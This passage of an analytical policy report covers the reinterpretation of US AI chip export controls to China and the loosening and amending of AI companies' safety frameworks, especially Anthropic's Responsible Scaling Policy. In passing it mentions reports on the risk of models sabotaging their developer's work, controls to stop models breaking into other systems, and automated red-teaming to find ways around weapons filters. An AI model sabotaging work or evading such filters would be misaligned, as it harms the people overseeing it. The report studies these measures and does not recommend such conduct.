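The H20 changes followed a trade dispute more closely than any new assessment of the chip. Under a truce reached in June 2025, China would issue licences for rare earths, the metals manufacturers need for strong magnets, and the United States would lift several new controls and allow licensed H20 sales. Washington thus reversed itself three months after halting the exports (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). CSIS objects that governments had never before treated export controls as bargaining tools, and had loosened them only when the buyer's conduct, the technology or the threat changed.

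President Trump and Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, arranged for Nvidia to sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) explains that the chips would pass through the United States so that the government could collect a 25 per cent tariff. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which probably made an import tariff more attractive than another share of the proceeds.

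The regulation that carried this out confirms the reported change in review standard. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January, officials consider an application case by case if the chip stays below two limits. Its total processing performance (TPP), roughly the number of operations it performs per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles, must be under 21,000. The bandwidth of its memory must be under 6,500 gigabytes per second. The seller must also certify, among other things, that:

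- exports will not delay any order from an American customer;
- total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what American customers have received;
- the buyer will screen anyone who uses the chips remotely;
- an independent American laboratory will test a sample from each shipment.

If Nvidia has shipped 600,000 chips of one model to American customers, it could send up to 300,000 to China. The cap is therefore looser for a chip that has sold well in the United States than for a less popular one, though both may be equally useful for training AI models. The laboratory test confirms that a chip performs as described, but cannot show who will use it after it arrives.

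The United States had taken the same step for slow drones in 2020. The bureau expected about 100 more applications a year. It limited the change to chips that go directly from the United States to users in China or Macau. If a Chinese company wanted the same chip for a data centre it owned in Malaysia, officials would still presume denial. The risk of military use is presumably no lower inside China, so it is hard to explain the distinction on that basis. But the limit does keep the chips passing through the United States, where Washington can test them and collect the tariff.

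Officials may have applied the new standard leniently. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals, according to three people with knowledge of the matter. Other exporters were waiting much longer. In a March 2026 CSIS survey of chip and information technology companies, 56 per cent reported average review times of more than 180 days.

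Few chips were exported at first, despite the new policy. Kessler told Congress on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). One reason was that Beijing was refusing most deliveries. In August, Beijing let in the first chips, for ByteDance and Tencent (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product line to China in its third quarter. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company's forecasts no longer included such sales, and Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported that shipments had stopped.

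In early December 2026 the January policy still appears to be in force. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists the changes the bureau made in November, and none of them removes the policy. Nvidia or AMD could still apply for a licence, but Nvidia is not shipping and China restricts imports.

Some members of Congress want limits that the Commerce Department could not relax by itself. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) describes two bills. The GAIN AI Act would stop companies from exporting chips with a TPP above 4,800, less than a quarter of the January limit, until they had met American demand. The Chip Security Act would require controlled chips to contain a way to verify their location. Both were still proposals when the article appeared in March.

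### Dependence or a lead in computing power?

Supporters of the sales want Chinese companies to keep relying on American technology. Huang argued in April 2026 that giving up the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country". According to Fudan's account, officials who favour exports expect foreign developers who use Nvidia's chips to also keep using its CUDA software, which makes it hard to switch to another company's chips. They also argue that cutting off supply entirely would push China to replace American products sooner, while limited sales of older chips would keep it a follower.

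Some evidence supports the concern about replacement. In 2025 the United States restricted exports of chip design software. CSIS reports that Beijing redirected funding to Chinese software companies and still treated the matter as urgent after Washington lifted the controls a few weeks later.

Opponents of the sales want to preserve the American lead in computing power. Maxwell Roberts of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy argued that the January conditions would not prevent a large increase in China's stock of chips, since the bureau would struggle to check where the chips went or what their owners did with them. Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security warned that exporting every newly eligible chip could narrow the American lead. If computing power limits how many large models Chinese companies can train and run, each H200 that reaches them helps them,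 even if it also makes them more dependent on Nvidia.

China's response in 2026 weakened the argument that selling it American chips would keep it dependent on them. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, thinks Beijing cares more about finding customers for Chinese chipmakers than about getting Nvidia's superior chips. A government can import just enough American chips to relieve its worst shortages and reserve the rest of the market for its own producers. American sellers get some revenue, but the sales create much less dependence than Huang hoped for.

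The case against selling H200s to China also has a gap. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese AI model shows signs of having been trained on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which are more advanced than the H200 and banned from China. Chinese companies may have used them in data centres in other countries. If so, refusing H200 sales to China would have denied them much less computing power than the export figures suggest. This is a good argument for controlling remote access, but a weak one for selling H200s, because Chinese companies could then use H200s as well as the chips abroad.

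### What did Washington reinterpret?

Judged against American rules alone, the January 2026 regulation is an amendment rather than a reinterpretation, because the bureau openly rewrote its own text. The Netherlands and Japan could complain that it reinterpreted the 2023 understanding only if that understanding covered sales of finished chips.

Nobody outside the three governments can tell whether the US broke its understanding with the Netherlands and Japan by allowing Nvidia to sell chips to China. US officials could argue that the understanding covered only chipmaking machines, because those are what the Dutch and Japanese rules cover, and that the US never promised anything about Nvidia's sales. A Dutch official could reply that the three governments restricted machines to keep China from getting advanced computing power, and that selling China the finished chips defeats this purpose.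 The argument over Chashma was similar, but the members in that case had a published clause about old agreements.

The United States has more visibly changed its account of what the controls are for. In 2022 the stated aim, as Rogowsky quotes it, was to "maintain as large a lead as possible" in AI and high-performance chips. The bureau still presents the January 2026 change as a way to protect American leadership, but it describes the conditions on H200 sales as a way to ensure that China's advanced computing capabilities "do not exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States". A government could meet the second standard while letting most of its lead disappear. Defenders can fairly answer that the H200 is not Nvidia's newest chip, that American customers come first, and that a lead need not be as large as possible to be sufficient. Even so, the new standard reflects a more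 permissive idea of what American security requires.

The change gives the allies a reason to doubt Washington's motives. The Netherlands and Japan make it harder for Chinese companies to produce chips that compete with Nvidia's by refusing to sell China the best chipmaking machines. If Nvidia can still sell to Chinese customers, these restrictions protect an American company's market at the expense of Dutch and Japanese exporters. CSIS reports that allies worry about being "left holding the bag" if Washington reverses course, and that they now question the real purpose of the controls it wants them to share.

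Some American decisions reinterpreted existing rules, usually to make them stricter. The rule on services by American citizens and companies originally covered support for weapons of mass destruction. In October 2022 the bureau decided that helping to produce advanced chips "could involve" such support, so it extended its licence requirement to chip engineers. CSIS calls this judgement novel. The bureau needed no new agreement from anyone, and it relied on a possible link between chips and weapons that would be very hard to disprove.

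### Chinese companies with data centres abroad

The clearest disputes over what a rule means concern Chinese companies outside China. Since November 2023, American rules have required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if the recipient or its parent company has its headquarters in China. In January 2025 the departing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips that also moved this requirement to a different section of the regulations. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) explains that exporters then asked the Bureau of Industry and Security whether the older requirement still applied.

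Both answers had some basis. The requirement was older than the Diffusion Rule, so it could reasonably survive the bureau's promise not to enforce that rule. But the Diffusion Rule had moved the requirement to its current place in the regulations, so the promise could also cover it. In guidance dated 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) chose the stricter answer and told exporters to keep applying for licences. A spokesperson told Quartz (2026) that the guidance only clarified requirements "in place since 2023". The bureau had the better argument, since officials are unlikely to have meant to free Chinese companies from a control while abandoning a rule that was mostly about other countries. But it had left the question open for a year, long enough for companies to buy and install many chips.

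In 2009 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and it repeated this in 2014. A Chinese company that could not buy an H200 could therefore legally rent access to thousands of them in another country. A client alert from the law firm Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), explains that the bureau's latest rule greatly narrows this position but keeps part of it.

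That rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is a combined TPP of 12 million. About 571 chips just under the January limit of 21,000 would reach it, which is very few for a modern data centre. Operators that already provide this much must obtain a licence within 90 days, by about 17 February 2027. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. Officials will review applications case by case.

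For future sales this is an ordinary amendment, but its implications for past projects are disputed. The Bureau of Industry and Security calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", and its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), presents the rule as a way to stop companies getting around existing restrictions. But Morrison Foerster considers several of the bureau's assertions about the legality of earlier data centre projects "contestable". Companies that relied on the 2009 advice could reasonably object if officials now treated those projects as violations. They have until 19 January to comment on the rule.

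Washington is also using the November rule to seek cooperation from governments outside the original three. The rule requires new licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of diversion, but exempts American-owned companies that meet reporting requirements. Countries that "tolerate evasion" could face import restrictions and tighter chip controls. Singapore is reviewing the measure, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026).

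The Biden administration's Diffusion Rule, by contrast, offered to double chip quotas, to as many as 100,000 of the most advanced processors then available, for governments that signed agreements aligning their export controls with American ones (White House, *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Such agreements could at least have recorded what each side had promised. The bureau never enforced the rule and has now formally rescinded it.

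### Do the existing lists cover AI models?

Governments disagree about whether the existing control lists cover AI models and their training data. Brockmann, writing for SIPRI, found that many are unclear about how to apply the shared standards. The lists were written for goods and for the software and know-how connected with them. A model might count as software if a company "specially designed or modified" it to develop, produce or use a listed item. The model or its training data might count as technology if it is "required" for a listed item's controlled performance. States interpret these phrases more or less strictly, and they generally exempt anything in the public domain, including many openly published models.

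Suppose a company in Arland, the imaginary exporter from the first section, trains a general model to recognise objects in photographs, then adapts a copy to guide a listed missile. The copy is probably covered as specially modified software, while the general model probably is not. Now suppose the company instead trains a single model on a large mixed collection of images, a tenth of which it chose and labelled for military use. One licensing office might treat the labelled images as evidence of special design. Another might decide that a model with so many civilian uses falls outside the lists. Neither would be reinterpreting a rule, because the members have not yet agreed on what the rule means in such cases.

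The United States briefly had a more precise rule. The Diffusion Rule created a control on model weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine how it behaves. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that it would have applied to unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations. Like the missile regime's range limit, this threshold would have become outdated as the technology changed, but exporters could have checked their models against it. The bureau removed the control in November 2026, along with most of the rest of the Diffusion Rule.

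## How have AI companies changed the meaning of their own safety commitments?

American export rules no longer single out the weights of the most capable AI models. Limits on what developers may build and release come largely from their own promises, although some laws now require them to publish their policies. Several companies have signed joint promises, whose text no signer can change alone. Many also have a frontier safety framework, a published policy on how the company tests its most capable models and what it will do if they reach set danger thresholds.

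Members of a supplier regime reinterpret rules partly because amending them requires everyone's consent. A company needs only its own board's approval to loosen its own framework, so it can usually amend the text openly. But when it does, it may also be changing how it interprets a joint promise, and no other signer has the authority to correct that interpretation.

### The joint promises

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. They promised to have their own staff and outside experts test new models before release, and to invest in cybersecurity and protection against insider threats for unreleased model weights. The promises about particular models applied only to those more powerful overall than "the current industry frontier", which included GPT-4 and Claude 2.

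If "current" means July 2023, the promises cover almost every leading model released since. If it means the date of each release, they don't cover a model that is slightly behind the leader when it comes out. The examples support the first reading. The companies also intended the commitments to last only until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, so a company that signed could now argue that the European Union's AI Act or a Californian law has ended them.

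Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and to publish a framework explaining how it would stay below them. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if safeguards could not keep the risk below the thresholds. The companies choose the thresholds themselves, with input from governments where appropriate, and are responsible for monitoring whether their safeguards are adequate (text reproduced in ETO's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024).

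Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a third document on 29 September 2026, after a hacking incident at the AI platform Hugging Face that involved OpenAI's models. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls the document the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, use the title under which President Trump published it, "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence".

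Under the accord, companies adopt controls to "monitor the capabilities and alignment" of their models and give oversight staff enough power to stop the models breaking into other systems. Outsiders assess the companies, and an independent committee of each company's board reviews reports on progress. None of the four points, as Duball summarises them, sets a danger level at which a company must stop. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" but announced no means of enforcing it.

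| Joint promise | Central undertaking | Where a signer has room to interpret |
|---|---|---|
| White House, July 2023 | Test models before release and protect their weights | Which models are beyond the "current" frontier, and when regulation replaces the promise |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Set thresholds, and hold back models that cannot stay below them | Each company defines its thresholds |
| Joint Commitment, September 2026 | Internal controls, independent audits and board oversight | What counts as a sufficient control or audit |

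Reactions to the accord differed mostly over whether companies should police themselves. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed it as a step towards a self-regulation standard that left other questions open. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies could reduce the harms.

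The signers can already interpret the audits differently, and the accord names nobody to decide between their interpretations. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reads the accord as advocating steps similar to "embedded evaluators", outside testers who work within a company with much the same access as its employees. A signer that invited an auditor to read selected documents once a year could also say that it had arranged an independent audit.

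### A policy that its author can rewrite

Anthropic has documented the changes to its framework unusually well, which makes it the best case to study but not necessarily the worst offender. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to apply stricter sets of safeguards if a model reached certain capabilities, such as giving real help with biological weapons. It called these sets AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 covered the models of the time, and ASL-3 added stronger protection against misuse and theft of the model weights.

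Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) describes the 2023 version as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep risks "below acceptable levels". If the safeguards were not ready in time, Anthropic would have to pause.

Under the current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 2026), a staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application", but the board must approve amendments. The officer and the chief executive propose each amendment, and the board consults the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees who help choose the board, before approving it. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect and log the differences. The governance rules contain no equivalent duty to publish the officer's judgment calls,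 so outsiders are much more likely to learn of an amendment than of a reinterpretation.

### What Anthropic admitted in 2024

In October 2024, when it replaced the first version, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and reported where it had fallen short. Anthropic (2026) keeps the findings in its public log of changes:

- It finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline.
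- It replaced the placeholder tasks that the policy specified for testing a model's autonomy, without first updating the policy.
- Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it make several attempts and scoring the best.
- In one area, it had not designed its tests to establish the policy's sixfold safety buffer.

The buffer was meant to cover the gap between tests. Anthropic had promised to test again whenever "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with improvements in training methods, had grown fourfold, and a model that passed should still have been safe after sixfold growth. Without a reliable buffer, a model could become dangerous before anyone tested it again. Anthropic admitted that its methods could not predict the buffer with confidence and that it had relied on rough estimates.

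Most of these were small breaches. The change to the autonomy tasks comes closest to a reinterpretation. Anthropic believed its policy allowed the change, but later acknowledged that an ambiguity in the text could be read as requiring a policy update first. It considered the new tests better, and they may have been, but an outsider could not have known that the text had two readings in practice until the company disclosed it.

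Anthropic then changed the rules to fit what it had learned. It clarified how to count the interval between tests and doubled it to six months, arguing that the shorter interval led to rushed work. It also stopped asking the board to approve particular tests in advance, because the most accurate tests changed too often. Anthropic made these changes openly and explained them. The weakness is that the same company found the shortfalls, judged that they posed "minimal risk" and wrote the looser rule. When Russia sold fuel to Tarapur, other governments at least recorded their objections.

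### Which insiders count?

The ASL-3 security standard requires Anthropic to protect its model weights against certain kinds of thief. Until May 2025, a footnote excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning skilled employees working under a foreign government's control. Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May, excluded any insider who was either sophisticated or state-compromised.

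The change of a few words removed two kinds of people from the standard. The first is an engineer who decides for personal reasons to steal the weights and knows how to hide it, whom the old footnote left within the standard because no government is involved. The second is an unskilled employee whom a foreign intelligence service has blackmailed.

Anthropic called this a "minor revision", and it was a formal amendment, with a new version number and a log entry. Its timing is harder to defend, because eight days later the company activated the ASL-3 safeguards for the first time, so it narrowed the standard just before it had to meet it. That does not prove that it would have failed the earlier standard. Insiders with legitimate access are among the hardest thieves to stop, and the security plans Anthropic had published in October 2024 included dividing up access and running an insider threat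 programme. But those plans were explicitly non-binding, and the footnote determined what the company had promised.

### A threshold that became hard to rule out

The policy also covered AI systems that can do AI research. From March 2025, the lower of its two thresholds for such systems, AI R&D-4, was the ability to fully automate entry-level research work. Once a model crossed it, Anthropic had to identify the main risks of the model pursuing goals its developers did not intend, and explain how it had reduced them.

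On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross this threshold, but added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. It still published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work, as it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

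Since 2024, the policy had required Anthropic to make an affirmative case that a model was "sufficiently far" from each threshold. On a strict reading, a company that can barely rule out a threshold has not shown that the model is far from it, so Anthropic had started to ask whether the model had definitely crossed the line instead of whether it was safely below. This is the nearest thing to a loosening reinterpretation in the policy's public history. It is mild, because Anthropic disclosed the doubt and did much of the work that a crossing would have required, but it did that work under a separate promise that it could have dropped without amending the policy.

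It had handled similar doubt more strictly the year before, when it activated the ASL-3 safeguards without being sure that they were necessary.

### Version 3.0

On 24 February 2026, two weeks after the Opus 4.6 decision, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends to the whole industry. At the most dangerous levels, the recommendations call for a strong argument that a developer's models will not lead to catastrophe. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Version 3.0 also dropped the general promise to pause if safeguards were inadequate.

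Anthropic replaced that commitment with duties to report. It must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining whether the benefits of its models justify the dangers. Outside experts must review any report that covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that can greatly accelerate AI research, if Anthropic has removed important details from the public version. Anthropic must also keep a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals, which it described as "not hard commitments".

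The research threshold rose too. Automating entry-level work was no longer enough by itself to trigger it. A model now had to be able to compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. A separate part of the policy covers sabotage by AI systems whether or not they reach that level, which preserves much of the old threshold's purpose.

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. Tests were too ambiguous to show when a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, for example, models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but slower laboratory trials did not establish that it was high. Governments had also done less than the company had hoped. Finally, some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company to provide, and Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that security able to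 stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

The policy describes the problem as one of collective action, in which each party's best choice depends on what the others do. If one careful developer stops, the others continue, and those with the weakest protections "would set the pace". Suppose Anthropic's models add 1 point to the total risk of catastrophe and its rivals' models add 4. A pause by Anthropic would remove its own point. But if its research and example had been holding the rivals' risk down by 1.5 points, and the pause ended that influence, the total would rise from 5 to 5.5. If the influence were only half a point, the total would fall to 4.5.

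The argument therefore depends on how much good Anthropic does by staying at the frontier, which is very hard to measure and which the company has a commercial interest in rating highly. Every other developer can make the same argument about itself. Christopher Ford defended American drone sales in much the same way, arguing that if the United States refused to sell, it would leave the market to less careful sellers. Both arguments may be right, but they never give the party making them a reason to stop first.

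Anthropic also pointed to a perverse incentive in its old rules. It had left the safeguards for its highest levels largely undefined, so it could have written them "to make compliance easy to achieve" and kept its commitment in name only. It preferred to say openly that it could not meet the original standard. A company that must pause if it finds a danger also has a reason not to find one, so a policy that requires honest reports may produce better information than one that requires a pause.

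One reply is that Anthropic could have kept its promise to pause and had an outside body decide whether its models had crossed a threshold, since a company may be tempted to misjudge its own models. Anthropic partly accepts this point in its policy, which describes third-party supervision of all leading developers as probably the best way to carry out its recommendations. But no such supervisor existed in February 2026, and Anthropic dropped the promise without waiting for one.

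### How firm was the promise to pause?

According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research group GovAI, earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Version 3.0 of the policy similarly describes the previous one as a promise to make Anthropic's own models acceptably safe, whatever its rivals did.

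Anthropic's earlier commitments already allowed exceptions. In 2023 it reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, but only in consultation with governments. In 2024 it widened this exception with a footnote that allowed it to lower its required safeguards if another developer crossed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to regulate.

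The company had also always called the policy a living document and could amend it at any time. A defender of version 3.0 can therefore argue that it only made explicit a condition that readers had overlooked.

This defence does not fully explain the change. Under the footnote, Anthropic could relax its safeguards only after a rival had behaved dangerously. Version 3.0 made the relaxation general, although Anthropic wrote there that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". The promise to pause was real but revocable, and Anthropic revoked most of it before any of the events described in its exceptions had happened. Because Anthropic published the rewrite, its current promises are clear, unlike the rules on the reactors at Chashma, where members still disagree about what China may sell.

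### Competitor clauses

A competitor clause lets a company relax its safeguards if rivals lack comparable ones. The footnote Anthropic added in October 2024 is an early example. These clauses differ in how much a company must prove before using them.

The most detailed clause is in the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. It allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities but without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also publicly acknowledge the change, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

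The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework treats some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because society gains little from them unless every relevant developer adopts them. The company's own adoption may depend on whether others follow, but it did not specify how it would decide that too few had.

Meta's thresholds depend on what other technology is already available. Under its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, Meta would stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack if the company could not reduce the risk. A model does not uniquely enable an attack if attackers could already get the same abilities elsewhere. If a rival released a dangerous model, Meta's next model could therefore fall below the threshold without any change in its abilities. Meta would not have to invoke an exception, so outsiders might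 not notice that the rival's release had loosened the rule.

Since version 3.0, Anthropic's clause has worked in the opposite direction. It starts without a promise to match the industry recommendations and accepts firmer duties in three situations:

- If Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
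- If strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their protection, and delay if necessary.
- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but will not necessarily delay.

The clauses have different effects when the evidence is unclear. If a rival releases a powerful model and nobody outside can tell how well it is protected, OpenAI's safeguards stay in place because it cannot confirm that the rival's are missing. Anthropic's duty to match the rival's safeguards does not begin, because it has no strong evidence that they are adequate. It would need such evidence about every relevant rival. If there are four, and Anthropic has an independent 80 per cent chance of getting strong evidence about each, its chance of getting it about all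 four is 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent.

Neither duty to delay covers the gap between the first two situations, where one rival is level with Anthropic and has weak safeguards. This is the case that worried the company when it wrote version 3.0.

| Policy | Where it starts | What can change it | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Its own safeguards apply | A rival's release without comparable safeguards | Confirm it, announce the change and stay more protective |
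| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Safeguards recommended for the industry | Whether other developers adopt them | No stated test |
| Meta, February 2025 | Stop if a model uniquely enables a catastrophe | Similar abilities available elsewhere | None needed, since the threshold is relative |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Its own safeguards apply | A rival crossing a threshold without equivalent safeguards | Acknowledge the risk and press for regulation |
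| Anthropic, since February 2026 | No promise to meet the industry standard alone | A clear lead, or rivals that are all demonstrably careful | Clear or strong evidence |

All four companies signed the Seoul commitments, in which developers promise to hold back any model they cannot make safe enough, with no exception for when rivals are careless. A company that makes such an exception can reconcile it with the commitments by defining its thresholds in terms of added risk, so that a model counts as tolerable if it adds little to the danger that already exists. The commitments probably permit this, since each company defines its own thresholds. But this definition makes the promise weakest when several developers are behaving recklessly, which is when the public would most want it to hold.

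Much like governments in supplier regimes, the companies openly amended their own policies and left the joint Seoul text unchanged, but came to read it as requiring less. Anthropic's announcement of version 3.0 of its policy did not mention Seoul, so it did not defend such a reading.

### Five months of amendments

Anthropic changed the new policy four times between April and July 2026. Version 3.1 clarified the research threshold, which readers had found ambiguous. "Two years of progress in one" could mean that AI capabilities improved twice as fast, or that researchers became twice as productive. Anthropic chose the first definition, which makes the threshold harder to reach.

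The policy illustrates the difference with numbers. If computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in a normal year, the total gain is ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for a gain of 81 times (9 × 9). If AI tools doubled only the pace of work on algorithms, algorithms would become nine times as efficient while computing power still tripled, for a total gain of 27 times. The company would then be well short of the threshold, even though its researchers were achieving twice as much.

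Anthropic maintained that the clarification did not significantly change the policy. Members of the missile regime did something similar in 2009 when they agreed on the meaning of "production facilities", but they had to persuade one another first. Version 3.1 also made explicit that Anthropic could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Nobody had suggested that the policy forbade pausing, and the new sentence does not require it.

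Version 3.2 tightened outside oversight by giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an external review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 changed the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons to require greater ability from the model but less damage from the weapons. In February, a model met the threshold if it could "significantly help" a moderately resourced team cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Now it must be able to stand in for one of a small number of world-leading specialists in making weapons whose consequences are comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

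By July, Anthropic had also tightened some of its reporting rules and loosened others. It must now disclose each place where it has cut something from a public Risk Report. But version 3.0 promised the complete reports to all staff with ordinary security clearance, while version 3.4 promises them to at least 200 employees and a lightly edited version to the rest. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the changes since the previous report under five headings, so readers can trace them without comparing the texts.

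| Date | Step | What kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Late tests, missing techniques and an unproven buffer | Small breaches, admitted later |
| October 2024 | Replacement of the autonomy tasks | Reinterpretation, admitted later |
| October 2024 | Six months between tests instead of three | Open amendment, looser |
| May 2025 | More insiders excluded from the security standard | Open amendment, looser |
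| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 found to be below a threshold | Judgement close to a reinterpretation |
| February 2026 | Version 3.0 | Open amendment, looser on pausing and stricter on reporting |
| April 2026 | Versions 3.1 and 3.2 | Clarification towards a higher threshold, then stricter oversight |
| May to July 2026 | Versions 3.3 and 3.4 | Open amendments in both directions |

Anthropic can point to at least one result from its roadmap. In February it set itself the goal of building an internal method for finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters that was at least as good as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early. The company judged this itself, using a comparison it chose between its automated system and bounty programmes it had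 run since April.

### A pause without a promise

In November 2026, shortly before its stock market listing, Anthropic announced that it had activated part of the policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish report that cites the Financial Times. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, and its chair, Max Tegmark, condemned the company for racing towards AI that can build its own successors.

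On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The company did this by choice, nine months after it withdrew its promise to pause.

Until 2026 the commitment to pause covered training as well as release, whereas a pause in general release lets a company keep developing models and using them internally. Amodei (2026) announced the step in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he wrote that stopping or pausing AI development altogether was "both infeasible and undesirable". He proposed legislation including speed limits on AI systems improving themselves, and described Anthropic's own measures as first steps that Anthropic hoped "to formalize over time".

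Amodei also wrote that he believed it was possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this optimism more than he argues for it. The objection matters because the promise to stop depends only on what the company believes, and outsiders cannot tell when that belief has changed.

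The pause counts in Anthropic's favour because it is evidence that a company can hold back without a rule requiring it to, much as nuclear suppliers refused to sell enrichment plants long before they had precise criteria. But Anthropic can end the pause as freely as it began it. Its policy page, updated on 2 December, still listed version 3.4, from July, as the current text (Anthropic, 2026).

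## How often do AI companies change their safety commitments without saying so?

Anthropic has published marked-up copies of five revisions of its policy, showing every edit. Most other companies publish only a summary of their changes, and xAI publishes neither. A company that loosens its framework without mentioning it has still amended it, since anyone can read the new text, but readers who rely on the summary will go on believing that the old commitment stands.

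### Comparing the versions

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026), a researcher at the University of Oxford, measured how often AI companies change their safety commitments without saying so. Zhu collected every public version of the safety frameworks of the twelve companies that have published one, along with nine companion documents and each company's own account of its revisions. Seven of the companies had released more than one numbered or dated version, giving 19 revisions to compare. Zhu traced twelve of these in detail, counted Anthropic's five marked-up revisions as fully disclosed, and did not trace two earlier revisions, one each from Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

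Zhu compared the older and newer texts one commitment at a time, counting as a commitment any statement that binds the company to a practice, however weakly, from "must" down to "may". Zhu recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed each older commitment, or moved it to another document. Commitments with no predecessor counted as new. A change was material only if it altered the commitment's scope or threshold, who acts, how firmly the company is bound, what it discloses or what follows from a test result.

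Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the company's own account would learn of each material change. There were three possible answers:

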